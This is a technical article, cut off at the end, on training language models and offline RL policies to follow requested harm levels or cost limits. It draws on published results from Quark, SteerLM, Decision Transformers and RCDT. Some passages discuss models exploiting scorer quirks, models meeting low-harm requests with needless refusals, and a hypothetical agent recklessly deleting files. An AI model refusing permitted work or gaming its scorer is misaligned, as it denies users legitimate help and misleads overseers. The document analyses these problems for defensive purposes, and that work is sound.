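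Lu and colleagues tested the model on 10,000 other, nontoxic prompts, always requesting the best group and sampling 25 continuations per prompt. In the table, DAPT is a method of continued pretraining, and perplexity measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 model predicts the text. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent text.

| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
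|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

The model was also prompted with each of the five groups' tokens during training. In each round, toxicity fell steadily from the worst group's token to the best group's.

Toxicity fell from round to round for every token, including the one for the most toxic group, because the groups are defined by rank and each round adds cleaner text to the pool. A middle group that covers scores from 0.2 to 0.3 at the start might cover 0.05 to 0.1 later. Its token then stands for a different level of toxicity, and the lenient settings gradually disappear. A developer who wants fixed thresholds can define the groups by fixed scores, or plot output toxicity for each token after the last round to see what level it now stands for.

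Sampling from all the groups would give the model more data for intermediate levels, but it weakens performance at the top level. When Lu and colleagues chose tokens at random for each new round, the share of validation prompts with a toxic continuation rose from 3.5% to 10.9%.

### Why a good result at the top level is not enough

A model's result at the top level is weak evidence of how well it follows requests for other levels. In one variation of Quark, the researchers trained a model on only the best group in each round, so it had no other levels to request. When asked for the top level, it was less toxic than the model trained on all five groups, with an average maximum toxicity of 0.115 compared with 0.194. Only 1.4% of prompts had a toxic continuation.

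Text from the model trained without the lower groups was much less varied, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 0.79 to 0.43. Its perplexity also rose, from 12.7 to 21.9. Training on the lower groups thus helped the model write well, but a toxicity score for the top level can't show whether the model learned to tell the lower groups apart.

Intermediate levels are also harder to match. A model can meet a request for the lowest harm by moving as far as possible in one direction, but for level 3 it has to stop at the right point. A model that has learned only "best" and "everything else" would do well when the best level is requested and give almost the same output for all the other labels. Much of the evidence on labels doesn't rule this out, including the experiments of Li and colleagues, who requested only the highest level or threshold.

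### Several attributes at once

SteerLM extends graded labels to several attributes. It trains one model to predict human ratings, uses that model to rate a set of conversations, and then fine-tunes a second model on those conversations with the ratings as labels. A last step samples new responses from the second model for further training. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected human ratings of 37,120 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. They left out the last step because it helped very little.

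The experiments used Llama 2 70B and normally requested a score of 4 for all five attributes. The model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4. A model trained the same way but without labels scored 6.29.

Wang and colleagues also varied the requested level for two attributes. Raising verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising complexity increased the reading level from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1, a small change for a scale on which raters used 0 for language children can understand and 4 for expert language. The reading-level formula only counts syllables, words and sentences, so it may miss technical content, but the difference between the two results is a good reason to draw a separate curve for each attribute. The paper describes the increase in reading level as gradual and gives the end points, which don't show the reading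 levels at settings 1, 2 and 3.

The model also had a toxicity label on the same scale, taken from Open Assistant, a public set of rated conversations. Wang and colleagues set it to 0 and report no results for other values, so the experiment doesn't test whether output follows the requested toxicity level.

### SteerLM 2.0

SteerLM trains a model to imitate responses that have certain ratings, but training doesn't check the ratings of the responses the model then writes. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) developed SteerLM 2.0 in *HelpSteer2* because the original method doesn't explicitly make responses follow the requested attributes.

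They start from Bayes' rule:

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response and a is the requested set of ratings. The last factor comes from a model fine-tuned without labels. The factor before it, the probability that the response has the requested ratings, comes from a reward model. Korbak used the same formula for "good" text, with a single tag instead of graded ratings.

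The reward model predicts only one number per attribute, so Wang and colleagues turn each prediction into a range of likely ratings. They rescale the prediction to a value r between 0 and 1 and use a Beta distribution with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r). A predicted rating of 3 gives r = 0.75 and a distribution with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of about 0.35 on the original scale.

Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target P and the model Q:

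KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y | a, x) × log[P(y | a, x) / Q(y | a, x)]

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the researchers sampled ten per prompt from the original SteerLM model, Q′. Each response i gets two weights:

wᵢ ∝ P(a | x, yᵢ) × P(yᵢ | x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x)

bᵢ ∝ Q(yᵢ | a, x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x)

After rescaling, each set of weights adds up to 1. The first weight, wᵢ, reflects how much probability the response should have, and the second, bᵢ, reflects how much the model currently gives it. Training pushes the response's log probability up or down in proportion to wᵢ − bᵢ, so the push disappears once the two sets of weights match. At the start, Q equals Q′, so each of the ten responses has b = 0.1. Training then makes a response with w = 0.3 more likely and one with w = 0.02 less likely.

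Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B this way for two rounds, with 20,000 prompts in each.

| Model | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, first round | 8.24 | 0.591 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

Only MT Bench improved, and the researchers also used it to choose among checkpoints, so it is the least independent of the four tests.

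None of these benchmarks measures whether the responses had the requested ratings. Wang and colleagues sampled responses for only one combination of ratings, with 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity, though they acknowledge that the theory requires many combinations. The divergence loss could in principle correct every level, but showing this would require training on requests from the whole scale and comparing the curves before and after.

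The choice of 2 for verbosity also shows why each new model needs its own curve. The earlier model used 4, but responses in the new dataset were about three times as long, and 2 worked better.

### Testing with another scorer and with people

A loss like the one in SteerLM 2.0 makes responses match the reward model's predicted ratings, including its mistakes. Quark has the same weakness, since Perspective scores served as both the reward and the evaluation. The developer should therefore draw the curve again using a scorer built from different training data. If the outputs fall into five distinct levels under the training scorer but only two under the other, the model may have learned distinctions that affect only the first scorer's ratings, or the second scorer may be less sensitive. Human ratings can help determine which explanation is right.

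Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, reran Quark using a toxicity classifier trained on comments from a Kaggle competition, then judged the outputs with Perspective. They found toxic continuations for 11.8% of prompts, compared with 3.5% in the original paper. For PPO, the figure rose from 4.4% to 13.0%. Using different scorers for training and testing may explain some of the increase, but other differences in implementation could also explain it.

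In a test of sentiment control, rewarding the model with raw classifier scores reduced both accuracy and variety. Dividing the scores into intervals and adding random noise within each one worked better, apparently because it kept the model from exploiting small quirks in the classifier.

Quark's advantage was less clear in human judgments than in its toxicity scores. In paired comparisons on the main test prompts, raters found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's 21% of the time and more toxic 7% of the time. They found it less toxic than DAPT's 12% of the time and more toxic equally often, even though Perspective rated a continuation as toxic for ten times as many prompts with DAPT as with Quark.

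The two kinds of test measure different things. The automatic test counts a prompt if any of 25 continuations is toxic. If every continuation has the same chance p of being toxic, the share of prompts that count is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵

A share of 36% corresponds to p = 1.8%, and a share of 3.5% to p = 0.14%, so raters who compare one continuation from each model will rarely see a toxic one from either. A human test of the worst outputs therefore needs to sample across score ranges, in the same way as when testing a scorer before training.

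To test whether neighboring levels differ, the developer can show raters two outputs for the same prompt, one requested at each level, in random order and without labels, and ask which is more harmful. If raters pick the output from the higher level only half the time, they can't tell the levels apart. With 400 independent pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 60% would be clearly above chance. Testing all four pairs of neighbors in a five-level scheme this way takes 1,600 comparisons.

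Careful procedures make direct ratings more consistent. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, collected several ratings per response, kept the three that agreed most and removed unreliable raters. Some of that increase comes from discarding ratings that disagreed, which a developer measuring harm may want to keep. Agreement on complexity reached only 0.416, so even human ratings may not separate neighboring levels of some attributes.

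### Recent tests of intermediate settings

Studies that train a language model on graded harm labels and publish the measured harm at every level are hard to find, even among those from 2025 and 2026. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) comes close. It trains a single model over a range of risk levels, and a developer can choose the level at deployment. However, the risk level is part of a reinforcement learning constraint and doesn't describe the score of a text. The paper argues that constraints on expected harm mainly control average behavior. For the same reason, an average alone is a poor test of a harm level. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains control tokens for separate safety rules, which a developer can combine as needed, but the tokens don't form a scale.

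Researchers have also tested other ways of steering a model at intermediate settings. *Persona Dosing* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations to produce a personality trait at a requested strength. It tested four target strengths for each of seven traits, 28 per model, and counted how many the calibrated method could reach.

| Model | Requests within reach | Average error for these requests | Requests within reach with coherent text |
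|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 22 of 28 | 6.1 points | 19 of 28 |
| Qwen | 20 of 28 | 6.2 points | 20 of 28 |
| Gemma | 14 of 28 | 4.7 points | 13 of 28 |

Gemma has the smallest error, but only because the average leaves out half of its requests, which were for levels it couldn't produce. A developer testing labels should also report which levels the model can't produce, since leaving them out makes the curve look better.

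*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) requested seven strengths of each attribute and had a language model rate the results on the same scale, after checking its ratings against people's. It compared its own steering method with written instructions such as "formality: 2/7". The line relating requested and rated strength was steeper for the steering method on at least 29 of 35 dimensions, so its outputs changed more across the scale. But a slope doesn't show whether the steps between levels are even. In the hypothetical harm table above, the slope is 0.115 per level, but only 0.04 without level 5.

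### When low harm brings short or evasive answers

A label for one attribute also requests whatever usually accompanies it in the training data. If attributes A and B have a linear relationship, the expected value of B at a requested value a is

E[B | A = a] = μ_B + ρ × (σ_B / σ_A) × (a − μ_A)

where μ is an average, σ is a standard deviation and ρ is the correlation. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.943 with correctness but only 0.060 with verbosity. By this formula, responses with a helpfulness rating of 1 have an average correctness of about 1.2, far below the overall average of 3.0. Their average verbosity is 1.9, almost the same as the overall 2.0. A model that learned these labels perfectly would respond to a request for less helpful text with answers that are mostly wrong and of ordinary length.

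Adding a second label only helps if the data contain enough examples of the requested combinations. Very few responses in HelpSteer2 can be both highly helpful and mostly incorrect, so a model has few examples of that combination to learn from.

With harm labels, the main concern is refusal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) noted that "I can't answer that" would probably earn a very good harmlessness score on prompts meant to provoke harm. Its raters had chosen the more harmful of two responses, and a refusal is unlikely to be chosen.

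The score a refusal receives depends on the scoring guide. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) grades responses to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and its lowest grade covers both refusals and harmless substitutes for the requested answer. A model trained on such grades could meet a request for level 1 with either. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses a scale from −3 to 3 and always gives 0 to a refusal without an explanation. Responses that explain the danger or offer some guidance score higher, so the top level contains no bare refusals. However, this scale mixes harm with usefulness. A threshold of 1 would exclude a bare refusal, which may be unhelpful but isn't harmful.

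Refusals can also make the curve look better than it is. Suppose that at level 2 a model refuses 10% of sensitive questions, and its other answers have an average harm score of 0.20. If refusals score 0, the overall average is

0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18

At level 1, the model refuses 60% of the questions, and its other answers still average 0.20. The overall average falls to

0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08

Measured harm can drop by more than half because the model refuses more often, even if the answers it still gives are no safer. To detect this, the developer can plot the refusal rate separately from the harm of the remaining answers, and include harmless questions that sound dangerous. The scorer may be biased on such questions. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), reward models trained for harmlessness did worse than those trained for helpfulness on safety tests where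 the right behavior was to answer.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) separates miscalibration, which means moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction, from side effects, which are unrequested changes in other attributes. For example, suppose a response normally scores 0.5 for both harm and length on scales from 0 to 1. The developer requests a harm score of 0.1 and no change in length, and the new response scores 0.2 for both. Harm fell by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so the miscalibration is 25%. Length also fell by 0.3, which is a side effect that a curve for harm alone would not show.

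Varying two requested levels together shows whether the model can control each one independently. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) combined five settings for helpfulness with five for harmlessness and scored the outputs on both. It used adjustable vectors instead of labels, and reported that both qualities changed smoothly in the intended directions. A developer with harm and length labels could test a similar grid. If harm rises with the requested length while the harm label stays fixed, the model has partly learned to reduce harm by writing shorter responses.

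The developer can then change the training data by giving refusals their own label, so that they don't define the lowest harm level. Adding full, careful answers to sensitive questions gives the model another way to meet a request for low harm. The developer can also choose examples with a similar mix of lengths at every level, so that the harm label doesn't also indicate length.

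## Cost limits set after training in reinforcement learning

Few language-model studies report the measured harm at every requested level. Researchers working on control policies, the models that choose actions for robots and vehicles, have tested limits set after training more directly. They train a policy on recorded behavior, then run it under a series of safety limits without retraining it. A simulator counts the safety violations, so the results don't depend on how a classifier scores harm.

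### Returns, costs and limits

In reinforcement learning, a policy observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and this repeats until the episode ends. The record of one episode is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost at each step, such as 1 if a robot is over the speed limit and 0 otherwise. For a trajectory τ with T steps, the return and the total cost are

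R(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

C(τ) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

The usual goal is to

maximize E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where E stands for the average over episodes and κ is the cost limit, which plays the part of the threshold. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy can meet a limit of 10 even if some of its episodes cost 30.

In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from recorded trajectories. Most offline methods for safe control require the cost limit κ to be set before training. They penalize cost during training and adjust the penalty's weight according to whether the estimated cost is above or below κ. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that changing κ during training could make this weight unstable, so a new limit requires another training run.

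### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, found a way to choose the return after training. Like Schmidhuber's reward commands, their method gives the policy the desired result as an input. The policy is a small GPT-style model that reads a trajectory much as a language model reads text. Each step provides three tokens: the return still to come, the state and the action. The return still to come at step t is

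R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

If an episode has rewards of 2, 0 and 3, the sums of the rewards from each step to the end are 5, 3 and 3. The researchers can calculate these sums because the episode is already over. During training, the model is given several consecutive steps and learns to predict the recorded action at each one. An episode that went badly is still a correct example of how to get a low return.

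At deployment, nobody knows the future rewards, so the user supplies a target return. The model takes an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. The program subtracts the reward from the target and adds the new target and state to the model's input, and the model then outputs its next action. If the target is 5 and the first reward is 2, the new target is 3.

In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on random walks through a graph, with a reward of −1 for each step before the goal. When asked for the highest possible return, it found the shortest paths.

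In another test, on nine datasets of simulated robots walking and running, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Behavior cloning, which imitates the recorded actions without any target, averaged 46.4, and Conservative Q-Learning, a leading offline method that estimates the value of each action, averaged 63.9. In most environments, the Decision Transformer also did about as well as behavior cloning trained on only the best-performing fraction of the data. Requesting a high return therefore had much the same effect as filtering the data, but the user could make the request after training.

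The requested value has to stay within the range of the training data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance closely follows the target return up to about the highest return in the dataset, but drops sharply if the user asks for more. The size of the drop depends on the model's architecture and the quality of the data.

### Adding a cost target

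The Constrained Decision Transformer of Liu and colleagues adds a fourth token to each step for the cost still to come. The user now sets two targets at the start, and the program updates both after every action:

Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ − rₜ

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ − cₜ

For example, suppose a user asks a robot for a return of 80 at a cost of 10. If the first action earns a reward of 2 and breaks a safety rule once, the targets become 78 and 9. After 7 violations, the cost target is 3, so the robot should act like the recorded robots that went on to commit 3 more. A harm label at the start of a response, by contrast, stays the same however much harm the text already contains.

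If the robot goes over its limit, the remaining cost target becomes negative. No recorded trajectory has a negative remaining cost, so the model has no examples of what to do after an overrun.

Adding the cost token to an ordinary Decision Transformer didn't keep the policy within its limit, so Liu and colleagues made two further changes. First, the model outputs a probability distribution over actions and samples from it, with a small bonus in training for keeping the distribution broad. They illustrate the benefit with three actions that earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The third has a cost of 10, but it isn't in the data, and the model wrongly predicts that it is safe. A policy that always picks the action with the highest reward has a cost of 10 every time. One that picks actions in proportion to their rewards chooses the third half the time, for an average cost of 5.

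The second change handles conflicting targets. A user may ask for more return than any recorded trajectory achieved at that cost, and the model might then exceed the cost limit in pursuit of that return. Liu and colleagues add training examples that pair such impossible targets with the best recorded trajectory within the limit. Suppose the best trajectory with a cost of 10 or less earned a return of 60 at a cost of 8. They label a copy of it with a target return of 80 and a target cost of 10, so the model learns to give up the extra return and keep the cost down.

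This also changes what the cost target means. In the original data, the target is an in-level label because it equals the trajectory's cost. In the added copies, it works as a limit label because the target is 10 and the trajectory's cost is only 8.

### Results at one limit

The experiments used five tasks with simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants". In the Run tasks, the robot earned rewards for moving fast between two boundaries and incurred a cost of 1 for each step on which it crossed a boundary or exceeded its speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earned rewards for following a circle that was partly outside the safe region. Episodes lasted 100 to 300 steps.

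Liu and colleagues generated the data by training another policy while gradually raising its cost limit, from 5 to 80 in four of the tasks and from 10 to 80 in the fifth. They then thinned the trajectories so that no combination of return and cost was too common. The dataset therefore had a wide range of costs by design, which ordinary records of robot behavior might lack.

The table shows the averages for a limit of 10. Returns are scaled so that 0 and 100 are the lowest and highest in each dataset, and a cost above 1 means the policy exceeded the limit.

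| Policy | Return | Cost divided by limit | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 83.0 | 0.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Without the added examples | 85.0 | 1.54 | 5 of 5 |
| Without random choice of actions | 86.0 | 4.55 | 4 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost token | 86.4 | 4.42 | 5 of 5 |
| Behavior cloning on safe trajectories only | 71.0 | 0.39 | 0 of 5 |

The Car-Run task accounts for much of the two largest averages. The deterministic policy incurred 17.5 times the permitted cost on it, but at most 1.43 times on the other tasks. Even so, the simple version with a cost token exceeded the limit on every task, so a model can train on correct labels and still fail to follow them.

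The last row shows the equivalent of filtering, which kept the robots safe but earned less reward and would require a new policy for each new limit. Four other offline methods, each trained for a limit of 10, had average costs between 1.2 and 3 times that limit. In these tests, then, the policy with an adjustable limit was no less safe than policies trained for a single limit.

### Changing the limit without retraining

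Next, Liu and colleagues kept the return target fixed and varied the cost target. At each setting, they ran 20 episodes with each of three trained copies of the policy. They compared the policy with multi-task behavior cloning, which predicts an action from the current state and the total cost of the episode. This baseline has no return target, and its cost input doesn't count down as violations occur.

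Within the range of the training data, the Constrained Decision Transformer's actual cost rose with the target and stayed below it. Multi-task behavior cloning also adapted to some extent. Liu and colleagues describe a strong correlation between target and actual cost, but they show it only as curves and don't report an average error for the different limits. Their exact figures are for a limit of 10, where the average cost ranged from 4.5 on Car-Run to 8.8 on Drone-Circle. Such a gap is acceptable for a limit, but it would be a large error if the user wanted a cost of exactly 10.

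The two methods differed most when the target exceeded the highest cost in the data. Multi-task behavior cloning had a much higher cost on Car-Run, and its return fell considerably on other tasks. The Constrained Decision Transformer's cost leveled off, and its return didn't show the same drop. Leveling off is good for safety, but it means that raising the target past a certain point has no effect, so a user who wants a looser limit than any in the data won't get the extra freedom.

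Liu and colleagues also held the cost target fixed while raising the return target. With the added examples, the return eventually leveled off and the cost stayed within the limit, whereas without them the cost kept rising until it exceeded the limit. A developer who changes one target therefore needs to check whether the policy still meets the other.

In *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, Su, Deng and Sun (2026) trained a Decision Transformer to control traffic lights for emergency vehicles in a simulated city. Lowering the target return from 100 to −400 raised the emergency vehicle's travel time from 72.4 to 138.2 seconds and cut the delay for other traffic from 16.8 to 5.4 seconds per vehicle. Each changed smoothly, without reversing, over the seven targets they tried. A dispatcher could therefore set a higher target for a cardiac arrest than for a minor call. But the return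 combines several goals in one number, so the dispatcher can't use it to set a maximum delay for other traffic. To limit that delay, Su and colleagues add a separate budget for it, following the Constrained Decision Transformer.

### A version with a cost penalty

The Constrained Decision Transformer learns to match its return and cost targets, although users want to maximize the return and only cap the cost. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this mismatch makes the model unreliable when safe, high-return trajectories are rare. Their method, RCDT, keeps both targets but changes the training in three ways.

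It first gives each trajectory a weight,

W = exp(α R(τ)) × sigmoid(γ(c_lim − C(τ)))

where α and γ control the influence of return and cost, and c_lim is a reference cost. The sigmoid function is close to 1 for large positive numbers, 0.5 at zero and close to 0 for large negative numbers. If γ is 0.1, for instance, a trajectory that costs 30 less than the reference has a factor of 0.95, and one that costs 30 more has a factor of 0.05. The second change uses a separate network that estimates future returns to push the policy toward actions with higher estimates.

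The third change is the cost penalty. Another network estimates the future cost of the policy's actions, and training adds this estimate, multiplied by a coefficient λ, to the quantity it minimizes. After each update,

λ ← max(0, λ + β(Ĵ − κ))

where Ĵ is the current cost estimate and β is a step size. The penalty grows while the estimated cost is above κ and shrinks while it is below. Here κ is a reference level for training, which Bai and colleagues set to 10 in all experiments. Users can still request other limits afterward.

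The researchers trained one policy for each of 34 robot and driving tasks and tested it at three limits: 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGym, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two groups of tasks. They reran the Constrained Decision Transformer in the same way. Returns in the table are scaled so that 0 is the lowest in the dataset and 1 is the highest.

| Group of tasks | Return, 2023 method | Return, RCDT | Cost divided by limit, 2023 method | Cost divided by limit, RCDT |
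|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (17) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The average cost exceeded the limit on 11 tasks with the 2023 method and on 5 with RCDT, but in one of the tasks where a car has to drive in a circle, the cost rose from 1.78 to 2.14 times the limit. The penalty seems to contribute to the lower costs. In a test with a simulated swimming robot, removing it raised the cost from 0.46 to 0.82 times the limit without changing the return.

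These figures are weaker evidence for adjustable limits than they seem, because each one averages over three limits. A policy that always had a cost of 15, whatever its target, would have costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 times the limit at limits of 10, 20 and 40, for an average of 0.875. It would count as safe in the table even though it breaks the strictest limit. A separate result for each limit would rule this out.

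The penalty could also make the policy less adjustable. It pushes the cost down toward 10 during training whatever target the model is given, and the weights reduce the influence of trajectories above the reference cost. Both favor strict settings over lenient ones. Li and colleagues faced a similar trade-off with their limit labels for language models, which worked best after they removed the lower thresholds.

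### Coverage and determinism

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when a policy of this kind gets the result it is asked for. With unlimited data and a perfect model, the probability of action a in state s, given a target g, is

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where β is the recorded behavior. The fraction compares how often the target follows this action with how often it follows from this state in general. Actions that led to the target more often than usual become more likely. Korbak's formula for "good" text reweights the training data in the same way.

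Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the policy comes close to its target return under three conditions. The first is coverage. From every starting state, the recorded behavior must reach the target with at least some probability α. The second is near determinism, which means that each action has a fixed reward and a fixed next state, except with a small probability ε. The third is that the target goes down by the reward received at each step, which the Decision Transformer ensures by subtraction. With H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is then limited:

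average target − average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If ε is 0, the right side is 0, and the policy achieves its target on average as long as α is above 0. With 100 steps, an α of 0.1 and an ε of 0.0001, the shortfall can be up to 12 out of a maximum return of 100. Reducing α to 0.01 raises the bound to 102, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum return. The bound describes the worst case, and a policy may do much better in practice.

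Coverage can also be hard to obtain in a fully deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task in which the first action leads to one of two paths. On the good path, the rewarding action gives a reward of 1, but the recorded behavior takes it only 10% of the time. On the bad path, it gives 0.5, and the recorded behavior takes it half the time. A return of 3 requires taking the rewarding action three times on the good path, with a probability of 0.001, or six times on the bad path, with a probability of about 0.016. A model asked for a return of 3 therefore favors the bad path by about 16 to 1.

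The model is more likely to take the good path than the bad one only if the target return is above H/2, and the bad path can't produce a return that high. But at most one in 10^(H/2) episodes of the recorded behavior has such a return. For a task of 20 steps, that is one episode in 10 billion. Methods that estimate the value of individual steps don't have this problem, since they need examples of each good step but not of a whole episode that combines them.

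Bai and colleagues extend the theorem to policies with both a return and a cost target. Coverage then applies to the two targets together. If a tenth of the trajectories have the desired return and a tenth have the desired cost, hardly any may have both. Their inequality for cost bounds only how far the average cost can fall below its target, but for safety it matters more how far the cost can rise above it. The proof seems to work in that direction too, because it bounds the size of the gap, but the paper doesn't state this result.

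Another test reduced the data's coverage by removing the trajectories with the highest returns. With the top 40% removed, the 2023 method's cost on one running task rose from 0.04 to 1.64 times the limit, while RCDT's rose from 0.08 to 0.75. The effect was irregular on other tasks. On a simulated two-legged walker, the 2023 method's cost rose to 0.86 times the limit with 30% removed, then fell to zero with 40% removed.

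### How luck misleads the policy

More data can fix poor coverage, but not labels that depend on chance. Suppose a policy can choose between two actions. The safe action always has a cost of 0, while the risky one has a cost of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Both actions appear equally often in the recorded data. A user who wants no harm requests a cost of 0.

Half of all the recorded episodes used the safe action, and all of these cost 0. The other half used the risky action, and nine-tenths of these also cost 0. The share of zero-cost episodes in which the policy took the risky action is therefore

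(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95 = 0.47

A perfectly trained model will take the risky action 47% of the time. Since this action has an average cost of 1, the expected cost is 0.47. A model that imitates the data without any requested cost would have an expected cost of 0.50, so requesting zero cost barely reduces it. This happens because the determinism condition fails. Coverage is excellent, with 95% of the episodes at the requested cost.

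The problem persists in longer tasks. When each episode contains 20 of these decisions, 64% of the recorded episodes include at least one costly accident. When the user requests a total cost of 0, the policy still has an accident in 62% of its episodes.

A policy can also do worse than the data when rewards depend on chance. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, one action always gives a reward slightly below 1, while a second rarely gives 1 and otherwise gives 0. If the second action gives 1 a tenth of the time, the first gives 0.9 and the second averages 0.1. A user who asks for a return of 1 gets the second action every time, because the first never gives exactly 1. Asking for 0.9 solves the problem. In the earlier example with the risky action, no other request works better, since the only other cost in the data is 10.

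Liu and colleagues recognized that lucky trajectories could mislead their policy. They altered the labels of up to 2% of the trajectories in one drone dataset to make costly behavior appear to have a low cost. They tried two defenses. One dropped trajectories with unusual combinations of return and cost, and the other paired each impossible target with a trajectory chosen at random from those near the best safe one. With 2% of the labels altered, the cost was 1.32 times the limit with the first defense and 0.86 times with the second, compared with 0.58 times on the original data. Dropping unusual trajectories works only if luck is rare. In the example above, lucky outcomes make up 47% of the zero-cost data, so they don't look unusual.

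### Single responses and long tasks

A language model writing a single response meets the determinism condition almost perfectly. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and adding a given token always produces the same new text. If the scorer is also deterministic, the score depends only on the words. Prompts vary unpredictably, but they are starting states, which the theorem allows to be random.

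Coverage is still a concern, and it must hold for each prompt separately. A dataset may have plenty of level 3 text overall but almost none for medical questions. The model then has to generalize from other prompts, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Limit labels make coverage easier because more responses fit each label.

A noisy scorer reintroduces the problem of luck, because some harmful texts get low harm scores by chance. If half the training texts are harmful, and a judge model scores the harmless ones correctly but randomly gives one in ten harmful ones a low harm score, then 0.05 out of 0.55, or about 9%, of the text labeled as low in harm is actually harmful. A model that fits this data perfectly will produce the same share of harmful text when asked for low harm. Averaging several scores for each text reduces random errors, but not consistent ones. Labels based on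 what happened after a response have a similar weakness. If the score records whether users complained, harmful answers that nobody reported will count as harmless.

The luck problem is most serious for a language model that carries out long tasks with uncertain effects. Suppose the model deletes files without checking for a backup, and nine times out of ten nobody needs them. If the cost records only whether someone lost data, most of these reckless deletions get a cost of 0, so the model will still make them when asked for zero cost.

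The developer can avoid this by labeling each action with its expected cost instead of its actual one. In the two-action example, the risky action would then have a cost of 1 even when it turned out well, and a request for 0 would always produce the safe action. But someone has to estimate the expected cost, and Liu and colleagues blame biased cost estimates for much of the fixed-limit methods' poor performance. A judge model could grade each action by the risk it carried at the time, though the labels would depend on how accurately the judge estimates risk.

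Long tasks also make it harder to keep the remaining cost up to date. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the cost of each step immediately. A robot's speed is easy to measure immediately, but the harm from a careless email may not become clear for weeks. Until then, the remaining cost target is too high, and the model keeps acting as if the limit allowed more further harm than it does.

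## Choosing and enforcing a threshold at deployment

Once a model responds to requested levels, the developer has to choose one for the product. The requested-versus-measured curve shows what each level usually produces, but safety targets normally concern the rare responses that break the rules. Choosing a level therefore requires a larger test and a margin for sampling error.

### Choosing the level

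The developer starts with a threshold and a target, such as letting at most 0.5% of responses to harmful requests score above the threshold. They collect a fixed set of harmful requests, along with harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse, like how to kill a computer process. The model then responds to every request at every level.

For each level, the developer counts the violations and needless refusals and calculates an upper confidence bound on the violation rate. The developer then deploys the loosest level whose bound meets the target. The table shows a hypothetical test of five limit labels with 3,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

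| Requested limit | Violations in 3,000 | Observed rate | Upper bound | Needless refusals in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.15% | 240 |
| Level 2 or lower | 2 | 0.07% | 0.28% | 130 |
| Level 3 or lower | 5 | 0.17% | 0.44% | 70 |
| Level 4 or lower | 12 | 0.40% | 0.76% | 52 |
| Level 5 or lower | 48 | 1.60% | 2.2% | 45 |

With a target of 0.5%, the developer would set the limit at level 3. At level 4, the observed rate is below the target but the bound is above it, so the true rate could easily be too high. A limit at level 4 would also prevent only 18 more needless refusals per 1,000 than one at level 3.

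Every row uses the same threshold and changes only the requested level. If outputs often exceed the requested level, the developer may have to request a level stricter than the threshold. If the model still refuses too many harmless requests at the best acceptable level, it needs more training.

### How much a clean test proves

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

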